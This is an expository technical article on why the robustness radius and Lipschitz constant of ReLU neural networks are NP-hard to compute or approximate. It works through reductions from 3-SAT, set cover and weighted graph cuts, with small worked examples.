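# The hardness of computing or approximating a neural network's robustness radius and Lipschitz constant

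## The two quantities and what it means to approximate them

A neural network's robustness radius at a given input is the size of the smallest change to that input that alters the network's decision. Its Lipschitz constant is the maximum rate at which its output can change as its input changes. Both quantities became important after 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues discovered adversarial examples, which are altered images that look unchanged to a person but that a well-trained image classifier gets wrong. A large robustness radius at an image means no such example lies close to it, and a small Lipschitz constant is one way to prove that the radius is large.

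For networks with rectified linear units (ReLUs), the robustness radius and the Lipschitz constant are both NP-hard to compute. No efficient algorithm can approximate them within useful factors on every such network unless a standard assumption of complexity theory is false. Robustness guarantees therefore rely on bounds, which can be far from the true values.

### ReLU networks and their slopes

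A ReLU network alternates affine maps, which multiply by a matrix and add a constant vector, with the function max(0, z) applied to each coordinate. With one hidden layer it computes

f(x) = W2 · max(0, W1 x + b1) + b2,

and deeper networks repeat the same step. An l-layer network has l affine maps and l − 1 hidden layers, so the formula above describes a 2-layer network.

At any input, each ReLU is either on and passes its argument along unchanged, or off and outputs zero. The activation pattern records which ReLUs are on. For a fixed pattern the network is affine, and the slope of a 2-layer network is W2 D W1, where D is the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every ReLU that is on and a 0 for every one that is off. The input space therefore splits into finitely many flat-sided regions, and the network has a constant slope on each. A network with n ReLUs has 2ⁿ conceivable patterns, but many of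 them may not occur at any input, and a bound that includes those can overestimate the slope.

A classifier computes a score f_j(x) for each class j, and its decision is the class c with the highest score. The margin of c over another class j is f_c(x) − f_j(x). The robustness radius r0 at x is the distance from x to the nearest input that the network classifies differently, which is where some margin reaches zero. A classifier with two classes, like those in the small examples below, needs only one output, whose sign gives the decision and whose absolute value gives the margin.

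The distance between two inputs depends on the norm. The l-infinity norm of a change is the largest absolute change to any one coordinate, the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the l2 norm is Euclidean length. The (global) Lipschitz constant L of a real-valued function g is the largest ratio |g(x) − g(y)| / ‖x − y‖ over all pairs of distinct inputs. The local constant is the largest ratio over pairs inside some region, usually a ball around the input of interest, so it is never larger than the global constant.

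Computing L from the slopes requires the dual norm. Suppose g is linear with slope vector a, and the input can move a distance of at most 1. Under l-infinity, every coordinate can change by 1 at the same time, so g can change by as much as the sum of the |a_i|, which is the l1 norm of a. Under l1, the sizes of the coordinate changes can add up to at most 1. g changes most when only the steepest coordinate moves, and the change is the l-infinity norm of a. Under l2, g changes most when the input moves in the direction of a, and the change is the l2 norm of a. For a = (3, −4), the largest change is 7 under l-infinity, 4 under l1 and 5 under l2.

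For a ReLU network with one output, L is the largest dual norm of any slope vector that occurs on a region. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves this by bounding L from both sides. L is at least this norm because a short step inside the steepest region, in the direction where the function changes fastest, changes the output by the norm times the step's length. L is also at most this norm because the straight segment between any two inputs crosses finitely many regions, the function changes on each piece by at most the norm times the piece's length, and the lengths add up to the whole distance.

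Maximising over gradients computed by software can give the wrong L, because a gradient may not exist where regions meet. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) gives the example 2x − max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which equals x and so has slope 1 everywhere. The software library PyTorch takes the derivative of a ReLU at zero to be 0, so it returns a slope of 2 at x = 0. The paper proves that this problem does not arise for almost every choice of weights, but the hard instances in complexity proofs are built by hand and may be exceptions.

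### From a slope to a certificate

Let g be the margin over one rival class, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of g. If the input moves from x by δ, the margin falls by at most L‖δ‖, so

g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − L‖δ‖.

The right-hand side stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ is below g(x)/L. Within that distance the rival cannot overtake, and therefore

r0 ≥ margin / L.

With several rival classes, the certified radius is the smallest value of margin / L among them. Weng, Zhang and colleagues proved this for every lp norm with p ≥ 1 and extended it to ReLU networks in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018). L can also be a local constant that covers only the ball of radius R around x. The certified radius is then the smaller of margin / L and R, because L may not hold outside the ball.

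L is the Lipschitz constant of the margin, and using the constant of the whole score vector instead gives a weaker certificate. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) starts from the whole vector, so its certificate is multiplied by a factor that depends on the norm: 1/2 for l-infinity and about 0.71 for l2. The factor allows for the worst case, in which the top score falls and the rival score rises as fast as the vector's Lipschitz constant permits. If the two scores share a steep term, that term cancels in the margin but still counts toward the vector's constant, which shrinks the certificate further.

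A certificate can safely understate r0 but not overstate it, so a certified radius must be a lower bound on r0, and the L used in the quotient must be an upper bound on the true Lipschitz constant. An attack searches for an adversarial example, and the distance to any example it finds is an upper bound on r0, but a failed attack proves nothing. Sampling doesn't give a certificate either, because the steepest slope among a thousand sampled points is only a lower bound on L, and dividing by it can give a radius larger than r0.

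Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) compare exact, bounded and estimated values in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*. For a toy digit classifier with 20 neurons per layer, they measured the smallest l-infinity change that makes the network assign an image to a randomly chosen other class, averaged over 100 images. The exact value was 0.078. The best attack needed a change of 0.081, and one of their certificates gave a guaranteed lower bound of 0.031. CLEVER, a score that estimates L from sampled gradients, gave 0.043. This was below the exact value, but the method doesn't guarantee that it will be.

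### Two ways to lose

The simplest upper bound on L, the product bound, multiplies together limits on how much each layer can stretch distances. An affine map with matrix W stretches distances by at most its operator norm ‖W‖, which under l2 is the largest singular value of W. A ReLU never stretches distances, so the whole network stretches them by at most ‖W1‖ · ‖W2‖ · … · ‖Wl‖. To bound the margin between two classes, one replaces the last matrix with the difference of its rows for those classes, whose operator norm under l2 is its Euclidean length. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) gives a machine-checked proof of this step.

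Consider what the product bound does to a network with one input and two ReLUs:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = 1 − |x|.

At x = 0 the output is 1, and it reaches zero at x = 1 and x = −1, so r0 = 1. The slope is −1 for x > 0 and +1 for x < 0, so L = 1, and margin / L = 1 equals r0. The first weight matrix is the column (1, −1) and the second is the row (−1, −1), each with l2 norm √2. The product bound on L is therefore √2 · √2 = 2, which certifies a radius of only 1/2.

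The product of the norms is 2 rather than 1 because it counts both ReLUs as on at once. At every x other than 0, only one is on. Without the other, each matrix shrinks to a single entry of size 1, and the product is 1. No activation pattern gives a slope of 2, even one that no input can produce, because if both ReLUs were on, their contributions would cancel and the slope would be 0. The first norm is computed as if both hidden units respond to the input, and the second as if their responses move the output in the same direction, but no step in the calculation checks whether both can happen together. Bounds that treat the two layers jointly are tighter, and on this network they give exactly 1.

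Rewriting a network cannot always make its product bound tight. Under the l-infinity norm, every ReLU network that computes |x| has a product bound of at least 2, whatever its width or depth, although the Lipschitz constant of |x| is 1. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) showed this in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*. They add the total change in a function's slope along a line to the size of the slope at both far ends, which gives 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 for |x|. This sum is at most 2k for a network with product bound k, so k must be at least 2. The same argument applies to 1 − |x|.

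A certificate can also fail when L is perfectly known. Take

g(x) = 1 − k · max(0, x − 1)

at x = 0, with k large. The function is flat until x = 1 and then drops steeply, crossing zero at x = 1 + 1/k. So r0 is slightly more than 1. The global Lipschitz constant is k, the product bound is also k, and the certificate is 1/k. With k = 100 the true radius is 1.01 and the certified one is 0.01. The ratio between them is k + 1, which has no upper limit, and a better algorithm for L would not improve it at all.

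Here a local constant fixes the certificate, because the slope is zero on the ball of radius 1 around the input, which certifies a radius of 1. But this does not work in general. Suppose the margin drops from 1 to 1/2 in a short, very steep step at x = 0.1 and stays at 1/2 after that. No input flips the decision, so r0 is infinite, but every ball around the input that reaches past 0.1 contains the step. As the step gets steeper, the largest radius that a local constant can certify settles at 0.1. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) even calls certification by local constants "equally limited".

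A good approximation of L does not give a good approximation of r0, so these are different computational problems. Conversely, knowing r0 exactly at one input gives only a lower bound on L, margin / r0, because the function may be steeper elsewhere.

### What "hard" means

Complexity theory deals with yes/no questions, and the one corresponding to r0 is whether an adversarial example lies within distance r of x. This question is in NP, the class of questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here the proof is the adversarial example itself, which can be checked by running the network on it and measuring its distance from x. A claim that the network is robust within distance r needs a "no" answer, which has no such obvious proof.

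A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. An algorithm is fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows at most like a fixed power of the input size. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, which means that some problems in NP have no fast algorithm. If they are right, no NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm either. To prove that a new problem is NP-hard, researchers use a reduction, which is a fast algorithm that turns any instance of a known NP-hard problem into an instance of the new one with the same answer.

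The classic starting point is 3-SAT. An instance is a list of clauses such as "u or v or not w", each with at most three terms, and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies them all. ReLUs can imitate such clauses. Give each variable an input coordinate, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Then

1 − max(0, 1 − u − v − (1 − w))

equals 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it fails. Add up all m clauses, subtract m − 1/2, and the output is positive exactly when every clause holds. Whoever could quickly decide whether this output can turn positive near some starting point could quickly solve 3-SAT. The sketch has one hole, which is that inputs are real numbers, and setting every coordinate to 1/2 makes every clause with three terms come out as satisfied. A full proof needs extra neurons that make such in-between values useless.

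NP-hardness of the exact value does not settle whether one can come close. Take the problem of splitting the points of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. The exact optimum is NP-hard, yet a simple fast algorithm always reaches at least half of it. The approximation ratio puts a number on this kind of success. An algorithm approximates r0 with ratio α if, on every network and every input, it returns a certified radius r with

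r0/α ≤ r ≤ r0.

For L, an upper bound is the safe estimate, so the returned value must lie between L and αL. The ratio α may be constant or grow with the number of neurons n, for example as ln n. An algorithm that always returns r = 0 never overstates the robustness radius, but it has no finite approximation ratio.

To prove that approximating the radius within a ratio α is hard, one uses a gap problem. The input is a network that is promised to have either an adversarial example within distance r or none within distance αr, and the task is to decide which case holds. With α = 10 and r = 0.1, the choice is between an example within 0.1 and no example within 1. An algorithm with ratio α would solve this problem. If the true radius is r0, its answer is at most r0 in the near case, hence at most r, and at least r0/α in the far case, hence more than r. So if the gap problem is NP-hard, approximation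 within α is NP-hard as well. The main difficulty in such a proof is finding a reduction that maps "yes" and "no" instances to radii that far apart, which is much harder than making the radii merely different. If one of the two cases can have an optimum of exactly zero, as happens for L in some deeper networks, then no approximation factor is attainable, however large.

One might hope that hardness afflicts certificates only, and that an upper bound on r0 with a guaranteed ratio is easier to find. It is not. Suppose r is a lower bound with ratio α, so that r0/α ≤ r ≤ r0. Multiply everything by α:

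r0 ≤ αr ≤ αr0.

If r is a lower bound on the robustness radius r0 and is within a factor α of it, then αr is an upper bound within the same factor. Dividing such an upper bound by α gives a lower bound again, so the two approximation tasks are equally hard. Weng and colleagues use this equivalence to apply hardness results that other researchers had proved for upper bounds to lower bounds. The conversion requires a known α. A practical attack gives an upper bound without guaranteeing how close it is to r0, so there is no known factor to divide by to get a certificate.

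The assumption P ≠ NP rules out only polynomial running times for NP-hard problems. It is compatible with an algorithm that takes 2^√n steps, which for n = 100 is about a thousand, whereas 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is the stronger assumption that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^o(n) steps, meaning that the exponent has to grow in proportion to n. The ETH implies P ≠ NP. Theorems that rest on it are somewhat less secure, but they give specific lower bounds on running time. These bounds depend on how much the reduction enlarges the problem. If a reduction turns n variables into a network with n² neurons, a lower bound of roughly 2ⁿ for the formula becomes a lower bound of only roughly 2^√N for a network with N neurons.

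## Why the robustness radius cannot be approximated efficiently

The SAT network sketched above accepts coordinates of 1/2, which stand for neither true nor false. Fixing this flaw proves that the robustness radius is NP-hard to compute exactly, but not that it is hard to approximate. A reduction from the set-cover problem rules out approximation ratios up to about ln n for the radius in the l1 norm, and a small change to the SAT network rules out every ratio in every lp norm.

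### A network that decides a formula

Katz and colleagues published the first proof in 2017, in the paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex. To keep inputs away from in-between values, they attached a gadget to each coordinate x that computes

max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x + ε − 1)

for a small ε, and they required its output to lie between 0 and ε. They claimed that an x between 0 and 1 meets this requirement only if it is within ε of 0 or of 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, point out that the claim is false. At x = 2ε both ReLUs are off, so the output is 0 and the input passes. In fact every x between 0 and 1 passes, including 1/2, and the gadget filters out nothing. Their replacement is

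max(0, 1/2 − x) + max(0, x − 1/2) − 1/2 = |x − 1/2| − 1/2,

which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues also repaired the reduction, in a different way, in a later extended version of their paper.

Sälzer and Lange then fit the whole formula into one hidden layer. For n variables and m clauses, their network computes

y(x) = Σ |x_i − 1/2| − Σ max(0, 1 − a − b − c).

The first sum runs over the variables and the second over the clauses. Here a, b and c are the values of the three terms in a clause, where a plain variable has value x_i and a negated one has value 1 − x_i. Each absolute value takes two ReLUs and each clause takes one, so the network has 2n + m ReLUs. In the box where every x_i is between 0 and 1, the first sum is at most n/2 and reaches n/2 only at the corners. At a corner, the second sum is zero only if every clause holds. So y equals n/2 somewhere in the box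 exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

A classifier's decision depends on a sign, not on whether its output equals n/2 exactly, so one more step is necessary. Suppose the formula is unsatisfiable and take any x in the box. Let e_i be the distance from x_i to the nearer of 0 and 1, so that |x_i − 1/2| = 1/2 − e_i. Rounding x to the nearest corner gives an assignment, and this assignment violates some clause. All three terms of that clause round to 0, so before rounding their values were the three distances e_i, e_j and e_k. Call their sum s. The first sum in y loses at least s because these coordinates are off the corner, and the clause costs a further max(0, 1 − s). Together they take away at least 1, so y is at most n/2 − 1 everywhere in the box. Therefore

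F(x) = y(x) − (n − 1)/2

reaches 1/2 if the formula is satisfiable and never rises above −1/2 in the box if it is not.

For example, the clauses "u or v" and "not u or not v" are both true when exactly one variable is true. At (1, 0), neither clause adds a penalty, so F = 1 − 0 − 1/2 = 1/2. At (1, 1), the second clause adds a penalty of 1, so F = −1/2. At (1/2, 1/2), where the earlier sketch failed, neither clause adds a penalty, but the first sum is zero, so F is again −1/2.

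The box consists of all points within l-infinity distance 1/2 of its centre, and F is negative at the centre when there are at least two variables. An adversarial example therefore exists within distance 1/2 of the centre exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so a polynomial-time algorithm for computing r0 would give a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT.

Sälzer and Lange also complete the proof that the question belongs to NP. An adversarial example can serve as proof of a "yes" answer only if it can be written with polynomially many digits, and the 2017 paper gave no bound on the digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the activation pattern. Once the pattern is fixed, the network is affine, so the search for an adversarial example becomes a linear program, and a solvable linear program with rational coefficients always has a solution with polynomially many digits. The difficulty therefore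 comes from the number of possible patterns. If the number of ReLUs is bounded, an algorithm can try every pattern and solve one linear program for each in polynomial time, however many inputs the network has.

The exact problem stays hard under many restrictions. Sälzer and Lange prove hardness even for networks whose weights and biases can only be zero, one positive number or one negative number, whatever those two numbers are. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that deciding whether a ball contains an adversarial example is NP-complete in every lp norm. The proof holds for inputs of fixed precision, such as pixel values, so the hardness does not depend on real numbers with unlimited precision.

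Smooth activations partly avoid this hardness. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) shows that finding the worst perturbation of a ReLU network's input is NP-hard, and recommends replacing ReLUs with smooth functions. If the loss is smooth, subtracting a large enough penalty on the size of the perturbation leaves a concave function, which gradient ascent can maximise. But a large penalty also keeps the perturbation small, so the method covers only small to moderate robustness and does not compute r0.

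We can infer little about approximation from the SAT network, because the proof controls F only inside the box. For example, the eight different clauses on three variables together exclude every assignment. If we add N variables that appear in no clause, F is −1/2 at every corner of the box, but moving the N unused coordinates outward from a corner by slightly more than 1/(2N) each raises F above zero. The radius is therefore at most 1/2 for a satisfiable formula and can be as small as 1/2 + 1/(2N) for an unsatisfiable one. For large N, an algorithm with a one per cent error could confuse the two.

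### Covering a set with a network

To rule out efficient approximation, one can start from a problem that is known to be hard to approximate, such as set cover. Given n elements and d sets S_1, …, S_d that together contain all of them, the set-cover problem is to pick as few sets as possible so that every element is still in at least one. A greedy algorithm that always takes the set with the most uncovered elements finds a cover at most about ln n times as large as the smallest. Work that Dinur and Steurer completed in 2014 proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln n unless P = NP. The o(1) term shrinks to zero as n grows, so this result also rules out a ratio of 0.99 ln n.

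Weng and colleagues extend this to the robustness radius in the 2018 paper that introduced the certification algorithms Fast-Lin and Fast-Lip. Each set S_j becomes an input coordinate u_j, which is 1 if the set is picked and 0 otherwise. The starting input is all zeros, so an input's l1 distance from it is the number of sets picked. If the network's output turns positive exactly when the picked sets form a cover, the l1 radius is the size of the smallest cover.

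Their warm-up proof allows only inputs of 0 and 1. Each element i gets the value

1 − max(0, 1 − Σ u_j),

where the sum runs over the sets that contain i. This is 1 if at least one of them is picked and 0 otherwise. The output is max(0, Σ − n + 1), where Σ is now the sum of the n element values, so it is positive only if all n elements are covered.

This network fails on real inputs because its l1 radius can be smaller than the size of the minimum cover. For example, with three elements and the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, every cover needs two sets, but setting all three inputs to 1/2 gives each element a total of 1 and makes the output positive at an l1 distance of only 1.5. Moreover, the output before the final ReLU is a concave function of the inputs, so the inputs that make it positive form a convex set, and linear programming can find the l1 distance to that set in polynomial time.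 The reduction would therefore not prove that computing the radius on real inputs is hard.

Weng and colleagues avoid half-picked sets by taking a maximum where the warm-up takes a sum. With δ = 1/d, each input first passes through

t_j = −max(0, δ − u_j) + max(0, u_j − (1 − δ)).

As u_j goes from 0 to 1, t_j climbs from −δ to 0, stays at 0 while u_j is between δ and 1 − δ, and then climbs to δ. It is positive only if u_j exceeds 1 − δ, that is, only if the set is almost fully picked. Each element i then gets

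v_i = the maximum of t_j over the sets S_j that contain i,

and the output F is the minimum of v_1, …, v_n. At the all-zero input every t_j is −δ, so F = −δ. The decision changes when F becomes positive, and an output of exactly zero counts as no change.

The first half of the proof, completeness, shows that a small cover gives a nearby adversarial example. Given a cover of r sets, the adversarial input has 1 in the coordinates of those sets and 0 elsewhere. Each set in the cover then has t_j = δ. Every element lies in one of these sets, so every v_i is δ and F = δ > 0. The l1 distance from the starting input is r.

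The second half, soundness, shows that if every cover is large, every adversarial example is far away. Suppose F is positive at some input u. Then every v_i is positive, so every element i lies in some set S_j with t_j > 0, and hence u_j > 1 − δ. Let Q be the collection of all sets with u_j > 1 − δ. Q is a cover because every element lies in one of its sets. Each set in Q contributes more than 1 − 1/d to the l1 distance, so the distance is more than |Q| (1 − 1/d). Therefore, if every cover has more than αr sets, no adversarial example lies within distance αr (1 − 1/d).

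So there is an adversarial example within r in one case and none within αr (1 − 1/d) in the other. The factor 1 − 1/d looks like a small loss, but it affects both cases equally. The inputs in the completeness half don't have to go all the way to 1, since anything just above 1 − 1/d is enough. If the smallest cover has k sets, the l1 radius is therefore exactly

r0 = k (1 − 1/d).

The radius is a known multiple of the cover size, so an algorithm that approximates one within a ratio α approximates the other within the same α. Weng and colleagues conclude that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the l1 robustness radius of ReLU networks with n neurons within a ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln n. Under the ETH, they also show that for some fixed c between 0 and 1, no algorithm that runs in 2^o(n^c) steps reaches that ratio. They don't give a value for c, so it is unclear how far beyond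 polynomial time this bound extends.

For example, take the elements 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the sets S_1 = {1, 2}, S_2 = {3, 4} and S_3 = {2, 3}. The smallest cover is S_1 with S_2, so k = 2, d = 3 and δ = 1/3. Element 1 lies only in S_1 and element 4 only in S_2, so v_1 = t_1 and v_4 = t_2. Since v_2 = max(t_1, t_3) and v_3 = max(t_2, t_3), they are never smaller than t_1 and t_2 respectively. The output is therefore min(t_1, t_2), and S_3 does not affect it.

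| Input (u_1, u_2, u_3) | t_1, t_2, t_3 | Output F | l1 distance from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | −1/3, −1/3, −1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1/3, −1/3, 1/3 | −1/3 | 2 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| (0.7, 0.7, 0) | 1/30, 1/30, −1/3 | 1/30 | 1.4 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1/3, 1/3, −1/3 | 1/3 | 2 |

The output becomes positive once u_1 and u_2 both exceed 2/3, so r0 = 2 · (1 − 1/3) = 4/3, which matches the formula. The input (1, 0, 1) corresponds to two sets that leave element 4 uncovered, so F stays negative.

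As the third row shows, half-picked sets give an output of exactly zero. The point (1/3, 1/3, 0) does too, at a distance of only 2/3, so the proof depends on the convention that zero counts as no change. The plateau at zero can be avoided by using the plain shift t_j = u_j − (1 − δ), which needs no ReLUs. This shift gives positive outputs at exactly the same inputs, because the sign of a maximum or minimum depends only on the signs of its inputs. The proof works unchanged.

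### How far the set-cover theorem reaches

The theorem covers only the l1 norm, and its construction depends on that norm. Under l-infinity, moving every coordinate by the same amount gives the same distance as moving just one, so the nearest adversarial example corresponds to selecting every set at once. Every coordinate rises just above 1 − 1/d, all elements are covered, and the radius is 1 − 1/d (2/3 in the example), whatever the size of the smallest cover. The radius therefore gives no information about set cover, and the construction doesn't show hardness for l-infinity, the norm that verification work on images uses most.

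For finite p above 1, the gap shrinks but does not disappear. An input with k coordinates just above 1 − 1/d and zeros elsewhere has an lp distance of about k^(1/p) (1 − 1/d), and by the soundness argument no closer input changes the decision. A gap of ln n between cover sizes therefore becomes a gap of (ln n)^(1/p) between radii. For n = 10,000, ln n is about 9.2, so the l2 version rules out ratios only up to about 3, the square root of 9.2.

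The count of neurons is also generous. Weng and colleagues treat each maximum and each minimum as a single node, but a ReLU network has to build them from pairs:

max(a, b) = a + max(0, b − a).

Each comparison takes one ReLU, plus two more in a strictly layered network to carry a forward. A maximum of q numbers takes q − 1 comparisons, so an element in q sets needs q − 1. The final minimum over n elements needs n − 1. The total is one less than the combined size of all the sets. The sets in the example have combined size 6, so the network makes 5 comparisons.

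The combined size can be as large as nd, far more than n. Suppose the hard instances have at most n^a sets, for some constant a. Then the number of ReLUs, N, is at most about n^(1+a), ignoring minor factors, so ln n is at least about ln N / (1 + a). With as many sets as elements, a = 1 and the excluded ratio could fall to half of ln N. With few sets compared with elements, the constant multiplying ln N stays close to 1. In both cases the excluded ratio still grows like the logarithm of the network's size, so it remains hard to approximate the radius within any constant ratio, and only the figure 0.99 is in doubt. The network's depth also grows, because comparing q numbers in pairs takes about log₂ q rounds, each with its own layer.

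A reduction from set cover cannot prove a much stronger hardness result than this. The greedy algorithm finds a cover within a factor of about ln n of the smallest, and on these networks it approximates the l1 radius equally well. Proving a much stronger result would require a different kind of network.

### A second decision boundary far away

We derive the following argument from the SAT network rather than quoting a published theorem, so we show every step. We give the network two places where its decision can change. One is far from the input and easy to find, and the other is close to the input but exists only if a formula is satisfiable.

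Start with the SAT network F, and clip each input before it enters:

clip(x_i) = max(0, x_i) − max(0, x_i − 1).

This equals x_i when x_i is between 0 and 1, 0 when x_i is below 0, and 1 when x_i is above 1. F is therefore evaluated at a point in the box for every input. If the formula is unsatisfiable, F is at most −1/2 on the entire input space, so idle variables pushed beyond the box no longer cause a problem.

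Take the all-zero input as the starting point, which stands for every variable being false. If that assignment happens to satisfy the formula, 3-SAT is already solved for this instance and no network is necessary. Otherwise F(0) ≤ −1/2. Now choose a number R > 1 and let

G(x) = max(F(clip(x)), x_1 − R).

G is negative at the starting point, zero. If the formula is satisfiable, F reaches 1/2 at a corner of the box, and every corner is within l-infinity distance 1 of zero, so r0 ≤ 1. If the formula is unsatisfiable, only the second part can make G positive, which requires x_1 > R, so r0 = R. An algorithm with an approximation ratio below R would tell the two cases apart and therefore solve 3-SAT.

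R can be arbitrarily large. It appears in the network as a single bias, so increasing it adds digits to one number but no neurons. For a network with N ReLUs, setting R to 2^(N+1) takes only N + 2 binary digits. Achieving even a ratio of 2^N is therefore NP-hard, and so is achieving the stricter ratio of ln N. The second part of G serves only to ensure that each decision occurs at some input, whatever the formula. Without it, the radius would be infinite for every unsatisfiable formula, and one could object that a network with the same decision everywhere is a degenerate case.

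The argument is nearly the same for other lp norms. A corner of the box is at lp distance at most d^(1/p) from zero, where d is the number of inputs. The far boundary x_1 = R is at distance exactly R in every lp norm, because the shortest way to reach it is to change only the first coordinate. The gap is therefore R / d^(1/p), and a larger R compensates for the factor of d^(1/p).

The ETH gives a sharper lower bound on the running time here than for set cover. The network needs about 4n + m ReLUs for n variables and m clauses, and by the sparsification lemma we can assume that m is proportional to n. Under the ETH, no algorithm that runs in 2^o(N) steps on networks with N ReLUs approximates the radius within any fixed ratio. Trying all 2^N activation patterns, with one linear program for each, finds the exact l-infinity radius in 2^O(N) time, so under the ETH even a rough approximation is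 not fundamentally faster in the worst case.

The radius is hard to approximate even when inputs are bounded and R therefore cannot be astronomically large. Images, for example, have pixel values from 0 to 255, so the l-infinity radius is at most 255 whenever some image gets a different decision. Suppose R = 254 and the starting image is black. If the formula is satisfiable, raising some pixels by one level flips the decision, so the radius is 1. If it is not, the decision flips only when a pixel reaches 255, so the radius is 255. No efficient algorithm can therefore guarantee an approximation ratio below 255 unless P = NP. An algorithm that always returns 1 achieves a ratio of exactly 255 without using the network.

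An attack on G easily finds an adversarial example at distance R, but finding out whether a closer one exists means solving the formula.

### The largest output over a ball

Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*, show that a network's maximum output over inputs within a given distance is also hard to approximate. Their network leads to a version of the two-boundary argument that needs only one hidden layer.

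They start from a graph whose edges have integer weights, some of them possibly negative. Splitting the nodes into two groups cuts the edges that run between the groups, and the weight of the cut is the sum of their weights. Deciding whether some cut has positive weight is NP-complete. The network has one input x_i per node and computes

f(x) = Σ w_ij |x_i − x_j|,

where the sum runs over the edges and w_ij is the weight of the edge between i and j. It has one hidden layer, with two ReLUs for each edge, and no biases.

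The function f is positive somewhere exactly when the graph has a cut of positive weight. If a set of nodes S gives such a cut, let x be 1 in the coordinates of S and 0 elsewhere. Only the cut edges contribute to f(x), so f(x) equals the weight of the cut, which is at least 1 because the weights are integers. Conversely, for any x, as a threshold moves from the smallest coordinate to the largest, the nodes above it form one side of a cut. The edge between i and j is cut while the threshold lies between x_i and x_j, a stretch of length |x_i − x_j|. So f(x) is the sum of the weights of these cuts, each multiplied by the length of the stretch where it occurs, and it cannot be positive if no cut has positive weight.

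Because the network has no biases, f(λx) = λf(x) for every positive λ. So if f is positive anywhere, it is also positive arbitrarily close to zero, and shifting the network makes the same true near any other point. Froese and colleagues use this to show that verification remains hard on essentially any set of inputs that contains a ball. Earlier proofs used the unit cube, which left open whether verification might be easier on sets of other shapes.

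They then deduce that no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the maximum over such a set within any constant factor, unless P = NP. An algorithm with a guaranteed factor has to return a positive number when the maximum is positive and cannot do so when the maximum is zero, so it would decide whether the network has a positive output. This proof relies entirely on the difference between zero and a positive number, and ratios are very sensitive near zero. A construction from the 2025 paper by Froese and colleagues illustrates this. It turns the search for k mutually connected nodes in a graph, one of each of k colours, into a network whose maximum is k + k(k − 1)/2 if such nodes exist and at least 1 lower if they don't. For k = 10 the two values are 55 and at most 54, a ratio close to 1. Subtracting 54 from the output changes them to 1 and at most 0, so an algorithm with any guaranteed factor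 would have to distinguish the two cases, although the network has the same shape.

A small extra term shows that the hardness doesn't come from the zero alone. Like the argument with G, this step is a derivation made here. Let

h(x) = f(x) + max(0, x_1) / R

and consider inputs whose coordinates lie between −1 and 1. If no cut has positive weight, f is at most 0 and the extra term is at most 1/R. The input with every coordinate at 1 reaches both limits, so the maximum of h is exactly 1/R. If some cut has positive weight, the maximum is at least 1. Both values are positive, their ratio is at least R, and R is again free.

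The same network settles the robustness radius. Consider the classifier h(x) − 1 at the all-zero input, where its value is −1. Let M be the maximum of h over the l-infinity ball of radius 1. Since h has no biases, its maximum over a ball of radius r is rM, and this reaches 1 when r = 1/M. Therefore

r0 = 1/M.

The radius is at most 1 if some cut has positive weight, and R otherwise. For this family of classifiers, approximating the radius within a given ratio is the same problem as approximating the maximum output within that ratio, which is NP-hard for every ratio.

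A graph with two nodes and one edge shows the jump. With edge weight −1, the classifier is −|x_1 − x_2| + max(0, x_1)/R − 1. Any difference between the coordinates lowers the output, so both must reach R to bring it to zero. With edge weight +1, moving the coordinates in opposite directions by slightly less than 1/2 brings the output to zero. It is easy to tell which case holds on two nodes, but on a large graph with mixed signs, no efficient algorithm can do so for every choice of weights unless P = NP.

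The classifier h(x) − 1 has one hidden layer, whereas the derivation with G used three and the set-cover construction used a number that grows with the instance. The hardness result cannot extend to smaller depth, because a network without hidden layers is affine and its robustness radius is the margin divided by the dual norm of its slope.

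## Why the exact Lipschitz constant is hard to compute with one hidden layer

The Lipschitz constant L is the dual norm of a network's steepest slope. With a single hidden layer, finding that slope is already NP-hard.

Any given activation pattern is easy to check, so the hard part of computing L is choosing the pattern. One matrix product and one norm give the slope for a pattern, and a linear program determines whether the pattern fills a region of inputs. The program maximizes t, up to 1, such that some input gives every unit that should be on an argument of at least t and every unit that should be off an argument of at most −t. The pattern fills a region exactly when the maximum is positive. As with the robustness radius, the pattern can therefore serve as a short proof that L is at least a given value, so deciding whether L is that large is in NP.

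Local search does not get around this. The slope is constant within each region, so moving the input slightly gives no hint of where a steeper region lies. Changing one unit at a time can stop at the wrong pattern. Take

max(0, 2x) + max(0, −x) + max(0, −1.5x).

The first unit alone gives a slope of 2. Turning it off, or turning on one of the others, leaves a slope of size 1 or less. But the other two units together give a slope of −2.5, so L = 2.5. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, compared two searches on a trained 4-layer network with two inputs. Simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse point to escape a local optimum, found a slope of 4.55, while a grid over the plane found 6.56. With hundreds of inputs, such a grid has far too many points to evaluate.

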